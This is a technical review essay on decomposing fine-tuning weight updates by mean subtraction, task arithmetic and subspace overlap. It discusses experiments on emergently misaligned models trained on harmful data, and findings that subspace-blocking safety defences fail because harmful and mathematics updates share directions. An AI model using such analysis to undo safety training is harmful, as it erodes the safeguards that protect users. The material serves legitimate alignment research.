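With only two runs, subtracting the mean update from each adds nothing to subtracting one update from the other, because each remainder is half the difference between the two updates, with a plus or minus sign.

Splitting weight updates into shared and task-specific parts works well for storage. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) describes a way to compress many LoRA updates into a mean, a few common directions and a short list of coefficients for each task, which can be used to approximately rebuild any of the original updates. What the mean represents doesn't matter for storage, but it matters a great deal if the mean is supposed to be what fine-tuning does in general.

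Suppose four updates each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they share nothing. Their mean has an energy (squared length) of 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so its length is 0.5. Each update's dot product with the mean is 1/4, so the cosine between them is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Squaring the cosine gives the fraction of the update's energy that lies along the mean. So 25% of each update's energy appears shared, only because the update itself makes up a quarter of the mean.

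For n unrelated updates, the false share is 1/n, or 50% for two, 10% for ten and 1% for a hundred. The remainders also look related when they aren't. In the example with four updates, any two remainders have a cosine of −1/3, as if the datasets had pushed the model in partly opposite directions.

There are two easy corrections. One is to compare each update with the mean of the *others*, which gives a cosine of zero in the example. The other is to correct the energy of the mean. If the updates have length 1 and their average pairwise cosine is s, then

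$$|\mu|^2 = s + \frac{1-s}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{n|\mu|^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

If the mean of four updates has an energy of 0.40, their average cosine is 0.2, so half of the apparent sharing comes from the averaging.

Nadaf met a related problem with activations. After removing a direction common to the activation shifts of three misaligned models, Nadaf used an index to measure how far the remaining shifts agreed. Random LoRAs of matching size scored 0.11, well above the 0.014 expected for random directions, because removing one common direction from three vectors leaves remainders that correlate even when the vectors have nothing else in common. The misaligned models scored 0.90, so the conclusion holds, but a score of 0.08 would have looked like sharing if compared with 0.014 instead of 0.11.

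Subtracting the mean can also mislead if the pool is lopsided. Suppose that three of four datasets contain harmful advice and each adds the same direction h to the weights, while the fourth is benign and adds none of it. The mean then contains 0.75h, so after subtraction each harmful run keeps only 0.25h and the benign run has −0.75h. The benign run now has the largest component along h, with the sign reversed, although it never learned harmful advice. More seeds won't fix this because it isn't noise. Subtracting a stated control avoids the problem because the researcher decides what to cancel, rather than leaving it to whichever datasets are available.

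### When subtracting weights subtracts behaviour

Even without noise, the effect of W_T − W_C depends on the model it is added to. Adding it to the control model gives the treatment model, but adding it to the base model gives W₀ + W_T − W_C, a model that nobody trained. Treating that model's behaviour as the specific effect of the treatment data assumes that the weight change has the same effect on the base model as on the control model.

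That assumption holds if the model's output is linear in its weights over the range that fine-tuning covers:

$$f(x;\, W_0 + \tau) \approx f(x;\, W_0) + \tau \cdot \nabla f(x;\, W_0)$$

Here f is the output for input x, and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the weights. If the approximation were exact, adding or subtracting two updates would add or subtract their effects on any output.

Ordinary task arithmetic must depend partly on the non-linear effects of the updates, even though fine-tuning often changes the weights so little that the linear approximation could plausibly have been good enough. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) applied ordinary CLIP updates to the linear approximation instead of the real model. With eight updates added together, the smallest model's average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%.

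One remedy is *linearised fine-tuning*, which trains the linear approximation of the model, so that updates combine exactly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the combined model to 76.5%. But it changes the training method, so it can't be used to find what an ordinary fine-tune has already learned.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain the success of ordinary task arithmetic by *weight disentanglement*, meaning that each update affects only the inputs of its own task:

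$$f\Big(x;\, W_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, W_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } t \\ f(x;\, W_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks}\end{cases}$$

If weight updates are disentangled, adding one for traffic signs should not change how the model classifies satellite images. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count how many predictions on one task change when they add another task's update. For CLIP, few predictions changed close to the base model, but more did when they scaled the updates above their trained size. A network with random weights did not show disentanglement, so it seems to come from pre-training. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) treats disentanglement as a property of a particular set of updates, so a network can have it for some fine-tunes and lack it for others.

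Disentanglement is of limited use for isolating a dataset's effect. The definition requires the tasks to have separate inputs, but a good control often uses the same questions as the treatment. An encyclopedia control would have separate inputs, but if it were perfectly disentangled from the medical data, subtracting its update would leave the model's medical answers unchanged. Emergent misalignment is also a failure of disentanglement, since it spreads beyond the topic of the training data.

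The condition that treatment-minus-control needs is therefore linearity. Two updates may affect the same inputs, and even use the same features of the model, provided that their effects add. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show how the two conditions come apart. Under the linear approximation, task j leaves task t alone if

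$$\tau_j \cdot \nabla f(x;\, W_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of task } t$$

They prove that this holds if the tasks rely on separate features inside the model, but point out that the guarantee fails when tasks share features, as real tasks often do. The effects would still add exactly. The equation also shows why two updates at right angles can still interfere: interference depends on the angle between one update and the gradients on the other task's inputs.

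### Training updates to stay out of each other's way

A method from 2026 encourages disentanglement during training. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty to the training loss for task j that grows with its effect on the inputs of every other task t. In the linear approximation the average squared effect is

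$$\tau_j^\top G_t\, \tau_j, \qquad G_t = \text{average over } x \text{ in task } t \text{ of } J(x)^\top J(x)$$

where J(x) holds the gradients of all the model's outputs. Whoever has the data for task t can compute G_t once and share it in place of the data.

The full matrix G_t is too large to store. For a single layer with a 768 by 768 weight matrix, it would have about 350 billion entries. Porrello and colleagues approximate each layer's part of G_t by combining two smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer of this size, the two matrices have about 1.2 million entries in total. Computing the smaller matrices for all eight image tasks took four minutes, using 128 examples per task.

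The table gives their results for the smallest CLIP model. The first two columns show average accuracy after adding all eight updates, first at full strength and then at the best strength found on validation data. The last two show the effect of subtracting one update to make the model forget a task. Separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.9%.

| Fine-tuning method | Eight added, full strength | Eight added, best strength | Accuracy on the forgotten task | ImageNet accuracy after forgetting |
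|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.0 | 73.5 | 20.4 | 60.5 |
| Linearised | 76.7 | 78.8 | 9.3 | 60.5 |
| Linearised with the penalty | 85.8 | 86.0 | 3.4 | 62.4 |

Adding eight ordinary updates at full strength left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. With the penalty, plain addition came within about five points of the separate models without any tuning of the strength.

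The gains were smaller for language. On six text tasks with T5-base, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%, while a competing method that needs the other tasks' data reached 81.3%. The penalty is exact only for linearised models, but it also helped when Porrello and colleagues fine-tuned just the attention layers in the ordinary way, raising accuracy on the image tasks from 78.2% to 83.1% at the best strength.

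The penalty suppresses any influence on inputs outside the task, which makes it awkward for studying what a dataset teaches. If someone trained on bad medical advice with ordinary chat as the protected task, the penalty would probably suppress the broad misbehaviour they were trying to explain. The method is better suited to building models that combine well than to diagnosing an existing fine-tune.

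### Weighting an update layer by layer

Instead of subtracting a whole update, one can try to find the layers where the specific part sits. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, do this to separate a task such as mathematics from the general ability to follow instructions. They use three models: a raw one such as Llama-3-8B, the version its developer trained to follow instructions, and a further fine-tune of that version. Chen and colleagues compute

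- the *instruction vector*, which is the instruction-following model minus the raw model
- the *complex vector*, which is the final fine-tune minus the raw model
- the *task vector*, which is the final fine-tune minus the instruction-following model.

The complex vector minus the instruction vector is exactly the task vector, by the cancellation above, so further subtraction can't help. Chen and colleagues add a new step, computing the cosine between the complex and instruction vectors in each layer. They take a high cosine to mean that the layer mainly serves instruction-following, and shrink or drop the task vector there. In one version, they rank the layers by cosine and scale each layer's task vector by a factor that rises evenly from near 0 for the most similar layer to 1 for the least similar. In another, they drop the task vector in every layer whose cosine reaches a threshold.

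They merged updates for mathematics, code and answering harmful requests on Gemma-2-9B, with the last at three times the strength of the others. Layer weighting beat plain task arithmetic on all four measures. For example, it lowered perplexity on ordinary text from 11.9 to 10.4 and raised the mathematics score from 82.4% to 84.3%. The results for Llama-3-8B were mixed, as mathematics rose from 66.3% to 73.2% but code fell from 29.9% to 23.8%.

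Some of the benefit may come simply from shrinking the update, since evenly rising weights average about one half. Chen and colleagues' results for Gemma with equal strengths allow a rough check.

| Method and strength | Perplexity | Mathematics | Code | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.0 | 12.3 | 71.7% | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Layer-weighted, 1.0 | 11.0 | 82.7% | 62.8% | 2.64 |
| Plain, 0.5 | 10.3 | 84.3% | 64.6% | 1.75 |

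The layer-weighted model falls between the full-strength and half-strength plain merges on every measure, as expected if the choice of layers made no difference. The earlier comparison is harder to explain this way, because the layer-weighted model was just as harmful as the plain one but had lower perplexity. Randomly assigning the same weights to the layers would help show whether the choice of layers matters.

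The cosine itself is also a doubtful measure of content. The complex vector is the instruction vector plus the task vector, so if the task vector is short, the cosine will be high whatever the task vector contains. For a task vector at right angles to the instruction vector and ρ times as long, the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

The cosine is above 0.95 whenever ρ is below about 0.33, so a layer can pass the threshold even if the task update is unrelated to instruction-following. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to make other models safer by subtracting an update that had made Llama-3-8B answer harmful requests. About 90% of the layers had cosines above 0.95, and dropping them did not harm the result. They conclude that a small part of the update encodes most of the task. That may be true, but the method may also have dropped the layers that fine-tuning had changed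 least.

### Bad data from four domains

If weight updates are additive, training on several datasets at once should also have roughly the same effect as adding together the updates from separate runs on each dataset. Nadaf tested this for emergent misalignment with the run described earlier, which trained on a mixture of harmful data from four domains. Four other runs each trained on a single domain, with the same amount of that domain's data as the mixture contained. Nadaf then added the four single-domain updates together without further training.

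The measure was again the rise in log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers. Training on the mixture of four domains produced a rise 12.6 nats larger than merging the separate updates did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Adding the separate updates therefore did not reproduce the full effect of training on the domains together.

The merged model scored lower than three of the four single-domain runs that went into it, whereas simple addition would have given about four times the score of a typical run. Part of the shortfall arises because a single domain already pushes the measure close to its limit. Nadaf therefore used the merged model as the baseline instead of the sum of the four scores.

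The bad mixture also scored 13.0 nats higher than the matched benign mixture described earlier, which suggests that variety alone doesn't explain the gap. Nadaf counts the two comparisons as one check, not independent confirmation, because they agree only because the merge and the benign mixture happened to score almost the same (115.6 and 115.2 nats).

The result also depends on the measure of misalignment. Fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the aligned answers too, by 83.9 nats in the mixture and 62.1 in the merge. If the score is the misaligned answers' log-probability minus the aligned answers', the mixture scores 9.2 nats *below* the merge, and the interval excludes zero. The comparison with benign data stays positive on this score, at +6.3 nats. Nadaf chose the misaligned answers alone as the main measure before the experiment, which guards against picking the favourable version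 afterwards but doesn't show that it is the better measure.

The models' written answers don't show clearly whether spreading the data across domains matters. The four-domain model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-domain models, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on only code and finance reached 41.0%. On the log-probability measure, the model trained on finance and sports together exceeded the finance-sports merge by 6.0 nats, while the two pairs that included code showed no excess.

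The claim that spreading bad data over more domains makes a model more misaligned rests on one measure in one model. There is stronger evidence that the effects of separate datasets don't simply add, because the jointly trained model differed from the merged one on both scores by more than chance would explain. Subtracting separately trained updates can't recover such interactions between datasets.

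## Measuring the overlap between two weight updates

Two weight updates can have a cosine near zero while their strongest directions overlap well above chance, as Altaf's instruction and Wikipedia updates did. Researchers measure this overlap by breaking each update into directions and comparing the spaces those directions span.

### Singular values and principal angles

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For an update ΔW,

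$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The vectors v_i are input directions and the u_i are output directions. Each vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its set. The singular values σ_i run from largest to smallest. When an activation x enters the layer, piece i of the update takes the amount of x along v_i, multiplies it by σ_i, and adds that much of u_i to the layer's output. The energy of the update is the sum of the σ_i².

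The *leading subspace* of an update is the set of all weighted sums of its first k directions. Each update has one on the output side and one on the input side. A rank-16 LoRA has at most 16 pieces, while a full fine-tuning update can have thousands.

The decomposition also explains why cosines between updates are so often low. The dot product of two updates is

$$\langle \Delta W, \Delta W' \rangle = \sum_{i,j} \sigma_i \sigma'_j\,(u_i \cdot u'_j)(v_i \cdot v'_j)$$

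Two pieces contribute to the cosine only if their output directions align and their input directions do too. LoRA runs with different seeds can therefore have almost perfectly aligned output directions and still have a low cosine.

*Principal angles* compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors at right angles to the pairs already found. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of these angles. For example, two adjoining walls of a room meet in a vertical line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is 90°.

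### Three measures and their chance levels

*Energy kept* is the fraction of one update's energy that survives projection onto the leading subspace of another. If U_k holds the first k output directions of the reference update, then

$$E_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert U_k U_k^\top \Delta \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2}$$

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. The measure isn't symmetric: update A may lie mostly within B's leading subspace while B lies mostly outside A's.

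*Mode Subspace Overlap* (MSO) treats the two updates alike. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, choose an energy fraction η, such as 90%, and keep just enough output directions of each update to reach it. This gives k₁ directions for one and k₂ for the other, and

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

This overlap score is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 when the smaller subspace lies wholly inside the larger. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5, as do two planes that share no direction but have two principal angles of 45°. Because such different pairs of planes can get the same score, it helps to look at the individual angles as well.

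The *Subspace Alignment Ratio* (SAR) comes from Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, who study how to merge fine-tuned models:

$$\text{SAR} = \frac{\lVert U_k U_k^\top \Delta \rVert_F}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F}$$

SAR is the square root of the fraction of energy kept, so it gives a higher number for the same overlap. A SAR of 0.8 means that 64% of the energy is kept. Marczak and colleagues set k to the smallest number of directions that reproduces the merged update to within 5% of its length.

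All three measures rise with k even for unrelated updates. A random unit vector in d dimensions keeps an average of k/d of its squared length when projected onto a k-dimensional subspace. The smaller subspace in MSO has min(k₁, k₂) such vectors, and MSO averages over them, so its chance level is

$$\frac{\max(k_1, k_2)}{d}$$

The table gives the chance levels for an output dimension of d = 4,096.

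| Measure | Chance level at k = 16 | Chance level at k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy kept | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Mode Subspace Overlap | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Subspace Alignment Ratio | about 0.06 | about 0.5 |

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an MSO of 0.25 is 64 times the chance level for 16-dimensional subspaces but equal to the chance level for 1,024-dimensional ones. Readers therefore need both the subspace dimension k and the full dimension d to interpret an overlap.

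Two updates can also easily overlap more than chance predicts. In full fine-tuning, a layer's gradient from one token is the outer product of an error vector and that token's activation vector, so the update's input directions come from activations on the training text. Activations on almost any text share a few strong directions, and this alone will probably make two updates from the same base model overlap on the input side. The overlaps with a seed repeat and with a control run on unrelated text are therefore better baselines than chance.

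### Same subspace, opposite effect

Reversing the sign of an update leaves its subspaces unchanged. If ΔW = UΣVᵀ, then −ΔW = (−U)ΣVᵀ, and the columns of −U span the same space as those of U. Suppose one update makes a model refuse harmful requests and another is its exact negative. Their MSO is 1 and energy kept is at its maximum, even though the two updates cancel when added together. Their cosine is −1, which shows that they are opposite.

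Overlap also doesn't depend on which input leads to which output. For example, one update might send input direction v₁ to output direction u₁ and v₂ to u₂, while another sends v₁ to u₂ and v₂ to u₁. The two updates have the same input and output subspaces, but their cosine is zero. More generally, k input directions and k output directions allow k² mutually orthogonal updates. For k = 16, that is 256 updates, and every pair of them can have an overlap of 1.

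A high overlap shows that two updates read from or write to the same directions, but it doesn't show whether the two fine-tuning runs learned the same thing.

### The shared starting point of LoRA runs

A shared random seed can also make two LoRA updates overlap. LoRA usually starts with a random A and a B of zeros, so two runs with the same seed start from the same A, even if their datasets differ. The gradient of A contains B as a factor, so it is zero at the first step and only B changes. After that step, both updates have the form BA with the same A, and their input directions lie in the space spanned by A's rows. Unless either B has less than full rank, the two input subspaces are identical. For rank 16 and d = 4,096, their overlap is 1 against a chance level of 0.004, whatever the two datasets contain.

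Later steps could in principle make the input subspaces diverge, but Ban and Ji found that A changes little. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) saw the same dependence on the starting point in RoBERTa-large. They also found that the B matrices were similar across five random starts on one task but dissimilar across four different tasks.

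They explain the asymmetry with a simple regression model. A random A usually works because activations are redundant and B can adapt to whichever input features A extracts. A random, frozen B would hurt performance more because it confines the output to a few arbitrary directions. In their experiments, freezing A at random values and training only B worked about as well as training both.

*IPA* (2025) reports the same-seed case on a larger scale, fine-tuning Flan-T5 on 27 tasks from a set of difficult reasoning problems. The A matrices again varied little between tasks, while the similarities between B matrices followed nearly the same pattern as those between full fine-tuning updates. For LoRA, comparing the output-side B matrices is therefore more informative than comparing the A matrices.

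It's less clear how task-specific B is. Ban and Ji measured similarity with principal angles and found that B matrices were moderately similar, even between classification and summarisation and between different seeds. Zhu and colleagues found them dissimilar across tasks, but the two studies used different models and similarity measures. Ban and Ji's two tasks also came from one instruction dataset, so a common format may account for some of the similarity.

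Anyone with access to the training can check for the artefact by computing the overlap separately for the input and output sides, in both the same-seed and different-seed pairs of the eight-run design. If the input-side overlap falls towards chance when the seeds differ, it came from the shared starting point. Comparing each trained A with its initial value shows how much of A was learned.

Downloaded adapters often come without their seeds, but a high cosine between corresponding rows of their A matrices is strong evidence that they shared one. For any invertible matrix R, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the update BA unchanged. Nothing would therefore make two runs that independently learned to use the same inputs store them in the same rows of A, in the same order and with the same signs. A common starting point would explain such a match.

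### Overlap as a predictor of merging

Marczak and colleagues compared cosine with subspace alignment on image-classification models, to find out why a model merged by task arithmetic gains a lot on some tasks and little on others. They scored each task by

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of merged model} - \text{accuracy of base}}{\text{accuracy of task's own model} - \text{accuracy of base}}$$

The cosine similarity between the updates was close to zero. Each task's cosine with the merged update had no clear relation to its score, but its SAR with the merged update correlated with its score at 0.88. Marczak and colleagues discuss only eight datasets, though, and a correlation of 0.88 over eight points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.98.

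The SAR with the merged update ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, so 56 to 76% of each update's energy lay in the merged update's leading subspace. The merged update is the sum of the task updates, so each is compared with something that contains it, as with the mean update earlier. If the updates read from different inputs and write to different outputs, the SAR can be close to 1 even though the tasks have nothing in common. Unrelated updates can also align by chance, and would have a SAR of about 0.71 if k were half the output dimension.

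Comparing the tasks in pairs avoids the first problem. Marczak and colleagues found higher alignment among two digit datasets and a traffic-sign dataset, and between two satellite-image datasets. The datasets of textures, cars and general scenes were less aligned with the rest. The tasks in the closely aligned groups gained the most from merging, presumably because their shared directions reinforce one another when the updates are added and outweigh directions that only one task uses.

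An experiment by Marczak and colleagues supports this account. They replaced all the singular values of the merged update with their average, which strengthens its weak directions and weakens its dominant ones. Both the alignment and the accuracy of the merged models rose. Subspace overlap therefore reflects something about how updates interact that cosine similarity doesn't measure, even if its absolute level is hard to interpret.

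### Safety, harm and mathematics

Ponkshe and colleagues used these measures to test whether safety training occupies its own part of weight space. Several defences are based on the assumption that it does. They find the leading directions of a safety update and restrict later fine-tuning along them, which is meant to block harm without affecting other learning.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, the *alignment update* is the weights of the developer's chat model minus those of the raw pre-trained model. Some experiments replaced it with a *safety update*, which the researchers made by fine-tuning the raw model on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned the chat or safety-tuned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems (the *useful* update) or 4,000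 unsafe BeaverTails answers (the *harmful* update). They used full fine-tuning throughout, so the LoRA artefact doesn't arise.

If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should overlap strongly with the alignment update, because one undoes the other and opposite changes span the same space. The mathematics update should overlap with neither. Ponkshe and colleagues found that all pairs overlapped above chance, but the strongest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates. The harmful and alignment updates were not the most strongly overlapping pair in any layer of any model. When the researchers replaced the alignment update with the safety update, the strongest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates.

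They also tested how the leading directions affect behaviour. They projected the useful and harmful updates onto the top k output directions of the alignment update, added the result to the chat model, and measured its accuracy on school mathematics problems and its harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also projected onto k directions drawn at random from the alignment update. Projecting onto the top directions kept about as much energy as projecting onto the random ones, but had more effect on behaviour. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when k was a quarter of the maximum, calculated from the published scores.

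| Model | Mathematics gain kept, top directions | Mathematics gain kept, random directions | Rise in harmfulness kept, top directions | Rise in harmfulness kept, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

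The leading directions of the alignment update amplify mathematics in four of the five models and harmfulness in all five. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any weight change along these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do, which is what they mean by a general learning subspace. This may be because later layers respond strongly to some of a layer's output directions and hardly at all to others, so that every kind of training uses the strong ones.

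The reverse experiment fits this reading. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, one-fifth of it harmful, and then removed the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematics performance both fell. Removing the top directions hurt mathematics more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate either way. General knowledge scores stayed level in the two models they checked, and refusals of harmless questions stayed at 3 to 6%, so a broken or over-cautious model doesn't explain the result. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate harmfulness from mathematics more cleanly, and neither did a different safety training method, which they tried on the smallest Llama. They report similar overlap in activations.

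The finding may be narrower than the title suggests. In the table, choosing the top directions instead of random ones more than doubles the share of harmfulness kept, from an average of 17% to 38%, but raises the share of the mathematics gain kept by only about half, from 19% to 29%. The mathematics figures are rough, since the full gain was as small as 7 points in one model. Still, the results are consistent with the leading alignment directions mattering somewhat more for harm than for other behaviour.

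The updates being compared also differ in how they were trained. The useful and harmful updates start from the same chat model and use the same recipe, whereas the alignment update starts from the raw model and reflects a developer's much longer training. That alone could make the first two more alike. For the safety-tuned models, Ponkshe and colleagues produced all three updates with one recipe, and the harmful and safety updates still weren't the closest pair, which partly answers this objection. But the useful run had 625 training steps and the harmful run only 125, so the harmful update may have a noisier leading subspace, which would lower its overlap with any other update. Repeating the runs with different seeds would show how large this effect is.

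Finally, two updates can share a subspace and differ completely within it. Ponkshe and colleagues give good evidence against defences that block a whole leading subspace, because mathematical tasks also depend on it. The shared subspace could still contain a narrower pattern specific to safety, such as a particular pairing of inputs with outputs, that none of these measures would detect.

### Five hundred adapters in sixteen directions

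*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture learn within one low-dimensional subspace per layer that is largely independent of their data and starting point. The analysis covers more than 1,200 models. The part most relevant to fine-tuning uses 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task.

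Each adapter has rank 16, so the 500 A matrices for one layer contain 8,000 row vectors. Kaushik and colleagues pooled these vectors, subtracted their average, and found the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They did the same for the B matrices. In every layer, most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions.

They then tested whether the subspace is good enough to use. They set aside nine tasks, built the subspace from some of the other adapters, and projected the nine held-out adapters onto it. They scored the model by comparing its answers with reference answers.

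| Adapters used to build the subspace | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| None (original adapters, not projected) | 73.7 |

With 450 adapters, projection lowered performance on the held-out tasks by only 1.4 points. In a related test, adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions performed far worse. So the subspace contains what the model needs for new tasks of this kind.

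But the number 16 is suspicious because it is also the rank of each adapter. If all 500 runs started from the same random A and A barely moved, the 8,000 rows would be nearly the same 16 vectors repeated 500 times, and the analysis would find at most 16 directions whatever the tasks were. The row-by-row comparison described above would show whether this happened. A common start can't be the whole explanation, because a handful of adapters would then be enough to find the shared directions, yet the held-out scores kept improving up to 250 adapters or more. B starts at zero, so any low-dimensional structure in B has to come from training.

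Kaushik and colleagues point out that A and B aren't unique, and that a cleaner analysis would decompose the product BA. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who trained the adapters, worked with the product in *Compress then Serve*. To store hundreds of adapters compactly, they approximated each update as UΣ_iVᵀ, with U and V common to all adapters and a small matrix Σ_i for each one. For up to 100 adapters, they recommend a shared rank of about n/2 + 7, where n is the number of adapters, which gives 57 for 100 adapters. For larger collections, they sort the adapters into clusters, each with its own U and V.

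Their results also show that preserved performance is weak evidence that a subspace contains an update, since settings with a relative reconstruction error just under 0.6 still kept at least 99% of performance. Real adapters were easier to compress than random ones, which suggests that they share a component, but starting from the same initial A would have the same effect.

Even if a 16-direction subspace captured all 500 updates perfectly, the tasks could still have taught the model different things. With 16 shared directions on each side, every Σ_i has 256 free entries, which hold whatever distinguishes one task from another. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues prove a related limit. If 500 updates of equal length were all at right angles to one another, a shared basis of rank 16 could capture at most 256/500, or 51%, of their energy.

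The overlap among the 500 adapters could come from the tasks, the recipe or the base model. All of them adapt the same version of Mistral-7B, at the same rank, to tasks from the same collection of written instructions. Only the task varies, so comparing these adapters can't separate the three explanations. Kaushik and colleagues leave isolating the individual factors to future work.

Their other evidence doesn't settle the matter either. They found low-dimensional structure in 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, but they decomposed the full weights, not the updates. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so 50 fine-tunes of one model are close to 50 copies of it. The method subtracts only an average vector from each layer, which leaves most of the base model's structure in place. The shared subspace may therefore be the base model's own, and learning anything about the updates would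 require subtracting the base weights first.

Networks trained from scratch have no common base, so they are a better test of universality. Kaushik and colleagues took nine image classifiers trained on largely separate datasets and rebuilt five of them, each from a subspace computed from the others. Average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%. However, the vectors in that analysis were individual convolution kernels, the small filters that such networks slide across an image. A 3 by 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the subspace was a few directions out of nine. Smooth or edge-like filters would also turn up in almost any network that handles images.

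For the adapters, a control run would be more informative than a larger collection. One could train a few dozen more adapters on the same base with the same recipe, using a different random A for each and shuffling the answers among the questions. If their updates fell into the same subspace as the originals, the ability to do the tasks could not explain why. Training the original tasks on a second base model of the same shape would show how much of the subspace is specific to Mistral.

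## Splitting weight updates by projection

Overlap scores measure how much two updates have in common. Projection splits each update into a part that lies along directions it shares with other updates and a remainder. Damirchi and colleagues built a projection method to edit models more precisely. For example, they wanted to subtract the toxicity a language model had learned from toxic text without subtracting whatever that text has in common with ordinary training data.

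The method treats each weight matrix separately and takes k updates, ΔW₁ to ΔW_k, through six steps:

1. Decompose each update by SVD, so that ΔW_i = U_iΣ_iV_iᵀ.
2. Form P_i = U_iU_iᵀ. This matrix projects any vector onto the update's *column space*, the set of all outputs the update can produce.
3. Multiply the projectors together: M = P₁P₂⋯P_k.
4. Find the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M only rescales, and keep those with an eigenvalue (the scaling factor) above 0.85.
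5. Put these eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix Z. The shared part of update i is ZZᵀΔW_i.
6. Subtract to get the unique part, ΔW_i − ZZᵀΔW_i.

A direction that lies in every column space passes through all the projectors unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. With two updates, the eigenvalues are the squared cosines of the principal angles between their column spaces, so a threshold of 0.85 accepts directions up to about 23° apart. Damirchi and colleagues set the threshold below 1 because fine-tunes on similar datasets rarely align perfectly.

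### A small example

Suppose a layer has a three-dimensional output with axes e₁, e₂ and e₃. Update A writes to e₁ and e₂. Update B writes to e₁ and to w = cos 30° e₂ + sin 30° e₃, which is 30° away from e₂. Then

$$P_A P_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.75 & 0.43 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.75 and 0. With the threshold at 0.85, only e₁ counts as shared, so A keeps everything it writes to e₂ as unique and B keeps everything it writes to w.

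If the threshold is 0.7 instead, e₂ also counts as shared. A then has no unique part, while B keeps a quarter of the energy it had along w. Multiplying in the other order, P_BP_A, gives the same eigenvalues but makes w the second shared direction, so A has a unique part and B does not.

*A spectral method for multi-view subspace learning using the product of projections* (Sergazinov, Taeb and Gaynanova, 2024) avoids this bias by averaging the product with its transpose. This gives a shared direction halfway between e₂ and w, whichever update comes first. The paper uses the method to separate shared from individual signals in two sets of measurements on the same subjects, such as two kinds of genetic data from the same tumours.

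With three updates, the order of multiplication still changes only the eigenvectors, but with four it can also change the eigenvalues. For example, four updates might each write to a single direction in the same plane, at 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°. When their projectors are multiplied in that order, the largest eigenvalue of the product is 0.83, and the updates count as sharing nothing. In the order 0°, 10°, 30°, 20°, it is 0.86, and they count as sharing a direction. With three or more updates, the eigenvectors also may not be orthogonal, in which case ZZᵀ isn't a true projector.

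### Rank and chance

The projector UUᵀ depends only on which directions an update can write to, so a direction with a tiny singular value counts as much as the leading one. This is a problem for full fine-tuning, which usually gives a square weight matrix a full-rank update. The column space is then the whole output space, and the projector is the identity matrix. Multiplying P_A by the identity leaves P_A unchanged, so every direction of update A counts as shared and its unique part is zero.

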